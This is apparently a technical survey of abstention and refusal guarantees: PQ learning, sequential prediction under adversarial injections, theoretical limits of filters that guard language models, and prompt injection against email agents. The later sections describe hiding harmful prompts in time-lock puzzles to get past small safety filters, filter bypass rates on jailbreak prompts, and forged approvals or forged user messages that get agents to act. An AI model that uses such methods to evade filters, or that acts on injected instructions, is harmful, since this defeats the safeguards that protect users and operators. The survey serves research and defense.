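With supervised representations and no deletions, the rule abstained on almost no clean images but stopped two thirds of the attacks. Deleting the badly placed training images stopped most of the remaining attacks. With those deletions, the rule answered 4.1% of clean images wrongly, compared with 5.6% for the linear classifier.

The researchers simulated these attacks by moving the representations directly along random lines. The results show that the classes are far enough apart for the defense to work against this kind of attack. They don't show that the defense would stop someone who searches for pixel changes that push the representation toward a chosen class, because such an attacker has some control over the direction.

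### Arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops all limits on the attacker's inputs. One motivating example is spammers who get explicit images past a filter by crude means, such as covering part of the picture with a large colored rectangle. The same problem can arise without an attacker. For example, a system trained before 2019 to find abnormal lung scans had never seen a case of COVID-19. In both cases, the paper assumes that the correct label depends only on the input, and that this rule doesn't change between training and use.

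Abstention is necessary here because if every training example is the same image, a system can't know the labels of other images. But abstention alone isn't enough, as an example with intervals shows. Suppose that numbers inside some unknown interval are positive and all others are negative. If the training examples at 3 and 5 are positive and those at 1 and 8 are negative, the system can abstain between 1 and 3 and between 5 and 8. It then makes no errors on any test input.

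Now suppose that all 1,000 training examples are negative. The unknown interval could lie in any gap between neighboring examples. If the system answers "negative" throughout some gap, the interval may be there, and an attacker could submit only numbers from it. If the system abstains in every gap, it abstains on practically every new number, including ordinary ones.

The guarantee becomes possible if the system looks at the test inputs, without their labels, before deciding where to abstain. Suppose there are 1,000 test inputs, and the system abstains in every gap that contains more than 10 of them and answers "negative" elsewhere. Since the unknown interval lies within a single gap, the system makes at most 10 errors. If the test inputs come from the same source as the training examples, gaps with more than 10 test inputs are rare, and the system abstains on only about 0.6% of the inputs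 on average. If an attacker crowds more than 10 inputs into one gap, the system abstains there.

This method requires the system to receive its inputs in batches, or at least be able to revise its decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a site could classify images immediately, then run the method once a day and send the rejected images for inspection. The problem is harder for a system that must make a final decision on each input as it arrives.

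### PQ learning and Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues call their version of this task PQ learning, where P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is the distribution of the test inputs. The learner receives n labeled inputs from P and n unlabeled inputs from Q. It also knows a class of candidate rules with VC dimension d, one of which is the true rule. Its output is a selective classifier (h, S). For a small target α, it must achieve two things with high probability:

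- Few test errors: P and Q may differ in any way, but at most a share α of inputs from Q get a wrong answer.
- Few rejections of training-like inputs: the system abstains on at most a share α of inputs from P.

The share of test errors counts errors among all test inputs, while the selective risk counts them among only the answered ones. If α is 1% and the system abstains on 90% of test inputs, up to 10% of its answers may be wrong.

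Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h from the class that fits all the labeled training examples.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share α of the test inputs, abstain wherever they disagree, including on future inputs, and return to step 2.
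4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on everything that remains.

In the interval example, h could be the rule that labels everything negative. The strongest rival is then an interval in the gap that holds the most test inputs, so Rejectron abstains on those inputs. It then does the same for the gap with the next most test inputs, and stops when no remaining gap holds more than a fraction α of the test inputs.

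Rejectron makes few errors because the true rule is a possible rival, since it agrees with h on every training example. When the search stops, no rival disagrees with h on more than a share α of the test inputs, so h is wrong on at most that share. This bound holds even if the attacker knows h and the whole algorithm when choosing the test inputs.

The number of rejections is small because the rejected region has a short description and contains none of the n training examples. Each round removes more than a share α of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/α rounds, and the rivals from these rounds fully describe the region. If a region with such a short description avoids n random inputs from P, it probably contains only a small share of the other inputs from P, at most about d/(nα), ignoring logarithms.

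A smaller α means fewer errors but more rejections. The two limits are equal when α is about √(d/n).

Any method that finds the best-fitting rule for a set of labeled examples can carry out step 2. Its input is n + 1 copies of each training example with its usual label, along with the remaining test inputs, each labeled with the opposite of h's answer. The copies force the new rule to agree with h on the training examples, and the flipped labels favor rules that disagree with h on the test inputs. However, finding the best fit can take a very long time.

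### The price in data

When test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, error rates normally fall in proportion to d/n. Rejectron's rate of √(d/n) is much slower. For intervals, which have a VC dimension of 2, Rejectron guarantees error and rejection rates of at most about 2.7% each with 100,000 training examples and as many test inputs. The corresponding guarantee for ordinary learning is below 0.1%. For linear classifiers with 1,000 input features, Rejectron would need about 600 million labeled examples to guarantee 1%.

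No other algorithm can do much better in general. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes and distributions, the error and rejection rates add up to at least a constant times √(d/n) on average, even with unlimited unlabeled test inputs. When an attacker chooses the test inputs, the system also needs a large batch of them, because the smaller of the training and test samples limits the guarantee.

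A made-up example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose 10,000 rare inputs each have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any draw from P, and all other draws give the same harmless input. Exactly 100 of the rare inputs are positive, and Q consists of the rare inputs in equal proportions. After a million training examples, about 37% of the rare inputs have not appeared. Abstaining on one of these adds one in a million to the rejection rate on P. Answering "negative" is wrong with a probability of about 1%, and each rare input makes up one ten-thousandth of Q, so answering adds one in a million to the expected error rate on Q. Whichever the system does for each unseen input, errors and rejections add up to about 0.37%. Here d is 100, so this total is much closer to √(d/n), which is 1%, than to d/n, which is 0.01%.

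Noise makes the guarantees much weaker. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below about 3.5%, however much data it has. The proven upper bounds for Rejectron are far higher, roughly 30% for errors and 57% for rejections, though it may do better in practice.

### How many test inputs the system may reject

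The limit on rejections applies to P, even though the system's job is to handle Q, because a limit on Q is impossible in general. If none of the test inputs resemble the training examples, the system may have to abstain on all of them.

The number of rejections on Q depends on how different the two distributions are. Their *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. One can produce a sample from Q by drawing inputs from P and changing a share of them equal to this distance. The system may reject all the changed inputs, plus the few it would have rejected anyway:

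rejections on Q ≤ rejections on P + total variation distance.

With 1% rejection on P and a distance of 0.3, the system may reject up to 31% of test inputs.

The true rejection rate can be much lower. If P spreads inputs evenly from 0 to 1 and Q spreads them evenly from 0 to 0.5, their total variation distance is 0.5, which gives a limit of 51%. But no input is more than twice as likely under Q as under P, so the system rejects at most 2% of test inputs.

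The adversarial version of this guarantee also protects other users. If an attacker replaces 30% of a batch, the system may abstain on all of the replacements. But with α at 1%, the untouched inputs it abstains on make up at most 1% of the batch, whatever the replacements are. The attacker therefore cannot use the replacements to deny service to many other users.

### Repeating a single mistake

Goldwasser and colleagues tested their approach on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 examples of eight lowercase letters, then built a test set in which half the examples were ordinary and half came from an attacker. For each of the eight letters, the attacker found one example the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, each with a barely visible change to a single pixel.

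SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain without using the test inputs, was wrong on 0.02% of ordinary letters and 76.78% of the attacker's set. The second figure apparently counts only the attacker's letters, since SelectiveNet made almost no mistakes on the others. Its abstention rule couldn't take into account that the same letter appeared thousands of times.

A simplified relative of Rejectron trains a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, then abstains on inputs that clearly belong to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the attacker's set and rejected few ordinary letters.

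In another test, half the letters were capitals, which the training data did not include. SelectiveNet achieved an error rate of 0.81% by rejecting mostly capitals. Seeing the test inputs is therefore not always necessary in practice. It matters most when someone concentrates those inputs where the model makes a mistake.

### From Rejectron to iterative Chow filtering

Later work has mainly focused on making PQ learning faster, because the best-fit search in Rejectron is intractable for many classes. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replaced this search with the easier task of avoiding only one kind of error, such as false positives. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates the inputs that h labels positive from those it labels negative. Within each group, the algorithm looks for rules that select test inputs but almost no training inputs,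 and it abstains on whatever these rules select.

They also proved that PQ learning is exactly as hard as this easier task, up to a reasonable increase in running time. PQ learning is still hard for some simple classes. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions (rules such as "A and B and not C") would solve a long-standing open problem about learning DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or".

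A different way of scoring avoids the slow √(d/n) rate. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge a fixed cost c for each abstention on a test input, as in Chow's rule, and 1 for each error. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) For each possible choice of abstentions, their method considers the worst loss that any rule consistent with the training data could cause, then picks the choice for which this worst loss is smallest. The average loss is then at most

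c × (share of test inputs that the attacker changed) + about 2d·log₂(2n)/n.

With c = 0.1 and 30% of inputs changed, the first term is 0.03. For intervals and 100,000 training examples, the second term is less than 0.001. The system does as well as one that knew which inputs the attacker changed and abstained on exactly those.

The two approaches measure different things, so this doesn't contradict the lower bound for PQ learning. Kalai and Kanade don't separately limit rejections from P. In the example with 10,000 rare inputs, the total variation distance is 0.99, so their similar bound for two distributions allows a loss of almost c, which is no better than abstaining on everything.

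The newest algorithms gain speed by assuming that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a normal distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such PQ learners whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of input features, for linear classifiers and decision trees among others. The method searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than under the training distribution. Nearly all the test inputs where the polynomial is very large must then be outliers, so the system rejects that region and searches again.

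In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026), Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues improved this filter by using the classifier's answers. Like Slice-and-Dice, their method treats the inputs that the classifier labels positive and negative separately. In each group, it rejects regions that are far more common among test inputs than among training inputs.

The training and test distributions do not have to match. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels every number from 0 upward as positive. All the test inputs are positive, compared with half the training inputs, but the training data includes plenty of examples like them, so the system does not need to abstain. The filter therefore rejects a region only if it is many times more common in the test data than in the training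 data.

The improvement is large for DNF formulas when the training inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. For formulas of size s, the running time is the number of bits raised to a power that previously grew roughly with √s and now grows with the square of log s. That almost matches the known running time for ordinary learning, where test and training inputs have the same distribution. Images and text don't follow such simple distributions, so these guarantees don't directly apply to today's AI systems.

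### Why the factor of two does not apply

These results, in which abstention is indispensable, seem to conflict with Tramèr's theorem. The theorem turns a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2, so halving the attacker's maximum perturbation removes the need to abstain.

Tramèr's classifier works because its search finds only inputs that the attacker could have reached from the original. This fails when the attacker moves in a random direction. The classifier receives only the point where the attacker stopped, not the line that led there, so it would have to search every line through that point. Those lines cover the whole space, so the search would find answers from every class. Halving the attacker's reach doesn't help, because half of an unlimited distance is still unlimited. If the classifier were given the line, it could search only that line and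 would usually find only correct answers.

However, the same attack is an ordinary small perturbation when measured in pixels, so Tramèr's theorem applies to it. The two results still don't contradict each other, because the impossibility result of Balcan and colleagues covers only classifiers whose sole input is the final representation, while Tramèr's classifier can search among the images themselves.

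One of the paper's examples illustrates the difference. Clean inputs have whole-number coordinates, the attacker can move them by up to 1/4, and the network stretches each move enormously in a random direction. A classifier that works from the network's output cannot withstand this attack without abstaining. But a classifier that sees the input itself can undo the attack by rounding, so that (1.1, 2.2) becomes (1, 2). Abstention makes up for the network's amplification of the attack, and a better network might not need it.

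Balcan and colleagues also remark that the limits Shafahi and colleagues proved for high-dimensional data do not apply to classifiers that can abstain, but this is true only up to Tramèr's factor of two.

PQ learning and Tramèr's setting define errors differently. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, the correct answer in PQ learning is "cat". In Tramèr's setting it is still "dog", because the label belongs to the original input. If the attacker could replace an input with any other, no detector could be robust in Tramèr's sense, because it would have to answer "cat" when a photograph of a cat is clean but not when the same photograph has replaced one of a dog.

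A PQ learner such as Rejectron also sees the whole batch before deciding where to abstain, while Tramèr's detector is a fixed function that judges each input separately. Tramèr counts an input as a failure if even one altered version of it gets a wrong answer, whereas PQ learning limits only the share of wrong answers in the batch. With α = 1% and a batch of 100,000 inputs, Rejectron's guarantee allows up to 1,000 errors. That may be good enough for a spam filter, but not for a system where an attacker needs only one harmful answer.

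## How often must a system abstain when attacks are mixed into its input stream?

A system that knows what its ordinary inputs look like almost never has to abstain on one of them. Without that knowledge, the total number of mistakes and false abstentions on some tasks grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs. These results assume that inputs arrive one at a time and every decision is final, whereas in PQ learning the system sees a whole batch before it decides.

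### The injection model

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, introduced the model. It starts with a fixed distribution of clean inputs and a true rule that gives every input one of two labels. The system knows only that the rule belongs to some class with VC dimension d. Then T rounds follow:

1. An attacker decides whether to plant an input, without seeing the clean input that would otherwise arrive.
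2. If the attacker plants one, it can be any input at all. Otherwise the system receives a random clean input.
3. The system gives a label or abstains.
4. The system sees the correct label, which follows the true rule even for planted inputs.

The attacker may plant any number of inputs, and the system is never told which ones. A wrong answer counts as a mistake on any input, but an abstention counts against the system only if the input was clean. The system can therefore count its mistakes but, as Heinzler points out, can never count its false abstentions.

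*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) gives speculative execution as an example. A computer guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it before the answer is known. A wrong guess wastes that work. Abstaining means waiting for the answer, as a computer that never guesses would. On ordinary programs, waiting counts as a loss because it gives up the gain in speed. On programs planted by an attacker, the aim is only to be no slower than without guessing, so waiting does not count as a loss.

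### Why a system that always answers fails

Suppose again that the true rule is a cutoff, here between 0 and 1, with negative labels below it. This class has a VC dimension of 1, and a system that always answers makes only about log T mistakes on clean inputs. An attacker can cause far more mistakes by planting 0.5, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the cutoff, then the midpoint of the remaining quarter, and so on. If the cutoff was chosen uniformly at random, each new label is equally likely to be positive or negative given the earlier labels. Every system that must answer then gets about half the inputs wrong.

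The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an attacker can force in this way. It is infinite for cutoffs, so a small VC dimension gives no protection here.

Abstention solves the problem for cutoffs. A learner that answers only when all the remaining cutoffs agree still never makes a mistake, and it can abstain on the attacker's midpoints without penalty. It abstains on a clean input only if that input falls between the largest known negative and the smallest known positive. Planted inputs can only narrow this gap, because their labels are true. Among the first n clean inputs, at most two would fall in the gap if they arrived last, and each is equally likely to be last. The learner therefore abstains on the nth clean input with probability at most 2/n, so the expected number of false abstentions over a million clean inputs is at most about 28.

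This cautious strategy works poorly when the positive numbers form an unknown interval, because it abstains on almost every new number until it has seen a positive one. The system does better if it risks answering "negative" whenever a number lies between two neighboring negatives. It can make only one such mistake, because that mistake reveals a point inside the interval and leaves only two gaps in doubt.

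### Abstain when both labels leave much uncertainty

The general algorithm also accepts a mistake if the system learns enough from it. The system keeps a set of candidate rules. For each new input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If both labels would leave more than three quarters of the current uncertainty, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more. If that prediction is wrong, the true label is the one that leaves less, so every mistake removes at least a quarter of the uncertainty.

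To measure uncertainty, Goel and colleagues used the idea behind the VC dimension. A set of rules *shatters* some inputs if it can label them in every possible way. Let ρₖ be the probability that the candidate rules shatter k random clean inputs, with ρ₀ = 1. Blanchard and colleagues combine these probabilities into one number:

Θ = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + βᵈρ_d.

The designer chooses β. A larger value gives fewer false abstentions but allows more mistakes.

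For cutoffs, with clean inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, ρ₁ is the length of the gap, so Θ = 1 + β × (length of the gap). With β = 1,000,000, the rule never abstains while the gap is longer than a millionth, and each mistake during that time at least halves the gap. After about 20 mistakes, fewer than one in a million clean inputs land in the gap.

The general limit on mistakes follows from how far Θ can fall. It starts at (1 + β)ᵈ or less, and it never drops below 1, because the true rule always remains a candidate. Each mistake multiplies it by at most 3/4, so

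mistakes ≤ d·log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

The limit on false abstentions takes one more idea. If some k inputs stay shattered whichever label the new input gets, then the candidate rules also shatter those k inputs together with the new one. When the system abstains, the uncertainties left by the two labels add up to more than 1.5Θ, and these enlarged sets must account for the excess of more than Θ/2. But if the new input is clean, an enlarged set is simply k + 1 random clean inputs, which Θ already counts with a weight β times as large. The enlarged sets therefore contribute at most Θ/β on average, and they can exceed Θ/2 with a probability of at most 2/β. Over T rounds,

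expected false abstentions ≤ 2T/β.

With β = T, the system makes on the order of d·log T mistakes and at most two false abstentions on average. For a million inputs and d = 1, the limit is about 48 mistakes. Raising β to 100 million lowers the expected number of false abstentions to 0.02 and allows only 16 more mistakes. These limits hold however many inputs the attacker plants, and even if the attacker reacts to everything the system does.

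The 2023 algorithm handled the probabilities ρₖ one at a time, starting from k = d. It guaranteed at most about d²·log T mistakes and 6d false abstentions. Goel and colleagues conjectured that the d² could be reduced to d, and Blanchard and colleagues have now proved it. With d = 10 and a million inputs, the guarantee improves from about 1,400 mistakes and 60 false abstentions to 480 mistakes and 2 false abstentions.

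### When the clean distribution is unknown

A system that doesn't know the clean distribution can't calculate ρₖ. It might try to estimate ρ₁ from past inputs by hiding each one in turn and measuring the share whose labels would then be in doubt. An attacker can ruin this estimate by planting the same input thousands of times. When the system hides one copy, the others still determine its label, so the estimated uncertainty falls toward zero even though the system has learned nothing new about clean inputs.

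Blanchard and colleagues avoid the problem by counting instead of estimating. Their new measure sums the weights of all groups of past inputs whose labels could change freely without contradicting the rest of the history. A group of k inputs has weight βᵏ, where β is now a small number. Because the measure is a total rather than a share, extra copies no longer dilute it.

Each new input can increase this total by a factor of at most 1 + β, and each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter. Since the total never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to βT. For false abstentions, the proof again uses the order of arrival. In any history, at most about 2d/β inputs would make the system abstain if they came last. If the attacker fixes all the attacks in advance, the clean inputs are equally likely to come in any order, so the i-th clean input triggers an abstention with probability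 at most about 2d/(βi). Summing these probabilities bounds the expected number of false abstentions by about (2d/β)·log T, and giving more weight to older inputs removes the logarithm.

The designer can then choose any α from 0 up to 1 and get on the order of Tᵅ mistakes and d·T¹⁻ᵅ false abstentions. For a million inputs and d = 1, the guarantees compare as follows, ignoring constants in the last three rows:

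| Clean distribution | Mistakes | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 48 | 2 |
| Unknown, α = 1/4 | 32 | 32,000 |
| Unknown, α = 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unknown, α = 3/4 | 32,000 | 32 |

With constants included, the proven limit on mistakes is about seven times the figure in the table, or roughly 6,900 at α = 1/2.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) gave the first guarantee of this kind for every class with a finite VC dimension, but it was much weaker. Its algorithm runs a separate learner for every possible guess about which past inputs were clean. The system has no way to identify the correct guess, so it combines all the learners, which adds errors. At the best balance between the two kinds of error, the bound was on the order of T^(3/4) for each, or about 32,000 in a million inputs before constants and logarithms.

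### Why it helps so much to know normal traffic

No algorithm can do fundamentally better than the trade-off between Tᵅ and d·T¹⁻ᵅ for every class. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, February 2026) proved this for the balanced case with d = 1, where the total number of mistakes and false abstentions must grow at least as fast as √T.

The example uses a tree in which every node has 1,000 children. The true rule marks the nodes along one secret path from the root as positive and all others as negative. A million inputs arrive in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block consists of random draws from the children of one node on the path, and exactly one of those children is positive. The next block uses the next node down the path. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the attacker plants all the others.

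When the system sees a new child in a block where the positive one has not yet appeared, answering "negative" has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and answering "positive" is usually far more likely to be wrong. Abstaining is a false abstention if this block is the clean one, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Every option therefore has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a mistake or a false abstention, and the system faces this choice for hundreds of new children in each of 1,000 blocks. What it learns in one block doesn't help it find the positive child in the next. The proof gives a total of at least about 200 mistakes and false abstentions.

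A system given the clean distribution can identify the 1,000 children in the clean block, so it can abstain on everything else without penalty. Within the clean block, it answers "negative" until it reaches the positive child. It therefore makes at most one mistake and no false abstentions.

Blanchard and colleagues extended this construction to every VC dimension and every α, so their upper and lower limits now agree to within constant factors. But the lower limits apply to the hardest classes, and the VC dimension alone doesn't determine whether a class is hard. Cutoffs also have a VC dimension of 1, yet on them the cautious strategy makes no mistakes and about 28 false abstentions without knowing the distribution. Edelman and Goel's example also assumes that attacks make up 99.9% of the stream, so it doesn't show that not knowing the distribution does as much harm when attacks are rare.

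In practice, a designer may have only partial knowledge, in the form of past inputs that someone has checked and found clean. Edelman and Goel ask how many such inputs are needed. Blanchard and colleagues' proofs contain a partial answer for some classes, including linear classifiers. If the designer has several groups of N clean inputs each, the system abstains on a new clean input with a probability on the order of d/N, while mistakes still grow only with d·log T. Doubling N therefore roughly halves the rate of false abstentions. The number of groups needed depends on the class and grows slowly with T.

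### Attackers who react

The proof for unknown distributions assumes that the attacker chooses the attacks in advance. If the attacker reacts to the clean inputs, reordering those inputs would also change the attacks, so the argument about the order of arrival fails.

Goel and colleagues had already shown that for classes with VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles, errors grow roughly with √T even against such attackers. Edelman and Goel proved a rate of about T^(2/3) for straight-line boundaries in the plane. Without abstention, an attacker who adds correctly labeled training examples can defeat every learner for this class by using many of them to cause an error on one chosen test input. This attack achieves little in the injection model, because one error hardly matters in a long stream.

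For linear classifiers with any number p of input features, Blanchard and colleagues obtain nearly the same trade-off in T as for attacks fixed in advance, but with extra terms on the order of p⁵·(log T)⁵. With two features and a million inputs, that expression is about 16 million, which exceeds the number of inputs, so the guarantee is vacuous at this scale. Nobody has yet shown that every class with a finite VC dimension can be learned against attackers who react.

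### When an abstention hides the label

So far, the system has received the correct label after every round, even when it abstained. This fits escalation, where a person decides the case and can report the answer. It fits refusal less well, because a system that turns a request away may never get feedback on whether the request was harmless.

When the clean distribution is known, this does not change the guarantees, because the algorithm needs a label only after a mistake, and a mistake is by definition a round in which it answered.

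Hidden labels cause a subtler problem when the distribution is unknown. If the system stores only the labeled inputs, its history contains only inputs it chose to answer, so the clean inputs in that history are no longer in random order. Blanchard and colleagues' system therefore stores every input without its label and uses labels only to discard candidate rules after a mistake. It also restores all the candidate rules at regular intervals, about every 14,000 inputs when T is a million, d = 1 and α = 1/2. This limits how many different sets of candidate rules the proof has to cover.

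The trade-off stays the same except for an extra term in the number of false abstentions, on the order of d·(log 2T)³. This term is negligible for long enough streams, but for a million inputs and d = 1 it is about 3,000, ignoring constant factors, compared with 1,000 from the main term.

### What the model assumes

All of these algorithms rely on correct labels. A single false label could make the system discard the true rule and lose its guarantees. As a first step, Heinzler gave an algorithm that tolerates random label errors, but only for cutoffs.

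The true rule must also stay the same. If a company changes its definition of spam halfway through the stream, the system may already have ruled out the new definition. The distribution of clean inputs must stay the same too, but if the attacks are fixed in advance and all labels are visible, the clean inputs only need to arrive in random order.

Computing time is another obstacle, because calculating the uncertainty typically takes time that grows exponentially with d. These results therefore show what is possible with limited information, but they don't show that a fast program can achieve it.

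Like Rejectron's guarantee, these limits allow some mistakes, so they are too weak where even one harmful answer is unacceptable. The model also sets no penalty for abstaining on planted inputs, even if there are a million of them, so it does not suit a service that sends each abstention to a person.

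## Can a filter always tell which requests to refuse?

A filter that can refuse requests cannot always tell which ones to refuse. Recognizing a harmful request may take more computation than the filter has available. A harmful request may also be word for word the same as a harmless one, so that only facts outside the text distinguish them. Impossibility results of this kind already allow the filter to refuse, so adding a refusal output (⊥) does not avoid them.

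### Filters with less computing power than the model

Companies usually guard a large language model with a much smaller one, because a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that this gap in computing power can make the filter fail. Their main theorem covers filters that read each prompt and accept or reject it. The designer may train the filter by sending prompts to the model and studying the responses, but the filter has no access to the model's internals.

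The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which date from the 1990s. Anyone can quickly lock a message in such a puzzle, but opening it takes a long chain of calculations that nobody knows how to shorten, even with many computers working in parallel. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, which decades of experience support but nobody has proved.

Take any language model M that gives harmful responses to some prompts, and any source G of harmless prompts, as long as G is varied enough. Then there is a modified model M′ and a source G′ of disguised harmful prompts with these properties:

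- M′ treats almost every prompt from G exactly as M does.
- Each prompt from G′ conceals a harmful request, and M′ responds almost exactly as M would to the same request in plain words.
- No filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ and prompts from G apart, except with a small advantage.

The model M′ runs long enough to uncover the concealed request, but the filter does not. The attacker doesn't need to share a secret with the model. Ball and colleagues also proved a similar result for filters that may make limited edits to a prompt, assuming there is a watermark that survives those edits.

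The theorem shows that no fast filter works for every possible model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result more broadly, as holding for any filter-based system, including future ones. But M′ is built for the proof, and a particular model may not share its weakness. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model contains.

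The researchers also tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get past safety measures, from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers hid the same prompts behind a little extra computation, Llama Guard 2 let through 66 to 88%, depending on the method. This fits the theorem, at least for small filters. But both filters also missed many of the unhidden prompts, so a large part of their weakness has nothing to do with computing power.

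### What refusal costs when prompts look alike

The consequence for refusal takes one line. Suppose a filter refuses a share a of the disguised harmful prompts and a share b of their harmless counterparts. The filter is itself a test for telling the two groups apart. If no efficient test can separate them by more than δ, then a − b ≤ δ, so

b ≥ a − δ.

A filter that refuses 99% of the harmful prompts must therefore refuse at least 99% − δ of the harmless ones. If δ is one percentage point, that is 98%, and a filter that refuses only 1% of the harmless prompts stops at most 2% of the harmful ones. Refusing at random doesn't help, and neither does a margin for estimation errors, because the filter gives both groups practically the same scores. The bound also applies to escalation if the filter decides which cases to escalate.

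Ball and colleagues prove that δ shrinks as the puzzle's key grows, but they give no figure for a key of any particular length.

How much this matters depends on how often ordinary users send the harmless counterparts. If these make up a share v of clean requests, the filter wrongly refuses at least v·(99% − δ) of clean requests. If v is one in 10,000, refusing every counterpart rejects at most 0.01% of clean requests, which most designers would gladly accept.

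The theorem allows G to be any varied source, including a program that imitates ordinary users. In that case v is close to 1, and the filter would have to refuse nearly everyone or let nearly every attack through. To attack a real model, though, an attacker needs a disguise that this particular model can undo, such as encoded text. Harmless requests that look like encoded text are probably rare, although refusing them all would block harmless requests from people who study codes.

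A system could also escalate these requests to a filter as powerful as the model. If they make up 1% of traffic, this adds roughly 1% to the total computation, whereas checking every request that way would roughly double it. But the smaller filter can't identify which requests to escalate if the disguised prompts look like ordinary traffic.

### Filters that check the response

In the theorem above, M′ answers the concealed request in plain language, so a filter that reads the response could catch it if the filter can recognize harmful text. Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters covers the case where the harm is hard to see in the response too. One of their examples is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company drop certain kinds of clients.

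For every model M and prompt x, one can construct another model M′ and a measure of harm such that all of M′'s responses to harmful prompts are harmful by this measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from M's responses to x. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The harm appears only after a calculation that takes far longer than the filter runs, which represents what happens when people use the response.

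This theorem matters most for plans, code and scientific designs whose effects are hard to predict. It matters little for plain instructions for making a bomb, since Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognize. The theorem also assumes a model that conceals harm in its responses, and there is no evident reason to expect this of an ordinary model.

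In their experiments, when jailbreak prompts passed the input filter, 59 to 90% of the responses passed the output filter too. These percentages include any harmless responses.

### When the same words can be right or wrong

More computing power doesn't help a filter decide whether to refuse a request if the text lacks the information needed to decide. This problem is common in *prompt injection*, where an attacker plants text in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to change what the agent does.

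Suppose an email asks an assistant to pay a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The assistant should pay if the approval is real, but an attacker could have made it up to get the money. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that attacks will increasingly take this form. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it contains and under what authority it moves, and an attacker can lie about any of these.

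Their theorem compares two situations that look identical to the agent. An action is appropriate in one and serves an attacker in the other. If the agent acts with probability p in the first, it must also act with probability p in the second, so

P(carries out the attack) + P(blocks the appropriate action) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

An assistant that pays 10% of such refunds pays 10% of the forged ones and blocks 90% of the genuine ones. Whatever share it pays, these two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. This is the bound on refusal with δ = 0, and it holds however powerful the agent is.

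This theorem still applies when the assistant refuses, because refusing a genuine request is one of the two errors. It stops applying if the assistant asks someone who can check the claim, such as the department head, because the two situations then no longer look the same. Escalating to someone who can't check the claim doesn't help.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that such pairs of situations exist in every deployment. They expect such pairs to be common because attackers can keep inventing new claims, while each method of checking covers only some of them. That is plausible, but an agent can also ignore every claim it can't check. As with disguised prompts, how much less useful this makes the agent depends on how often such claims are true and how much people need the agent to act on them.

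Their experiments show that agents are easy to deceive, but many of the errors were avoidable. In 150 scenarios, a user asked an email assistant only to read or summarize messages. An attacking model then rewrote an email repeatedly until the assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent a reply. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimized emails. The attacking model most often forged an earlier message from the user. A mail program could often expose such a forgery by searching the user's sent messages, so these cases look identical only to an assistant that can't search them.

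Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave two injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, pairs of emails that differed in one clause. Only one version claimed that the user or a company policy had authorized the assistant to act. The detectors separated the versions about as well as guessing, with scores of 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. This is weak evidence that no detector could separate them, because the texts differ. A detector trained to spot claims of authorization might do well, but it would flag true claims along with false ones.

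Extra information helped agents even when nobody was attacking them. In another test, agents received requests outside the tasks a user had delegated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no earlier exchanges to go on, but 7.0% after a history of legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%.

### Dropping suspicious text

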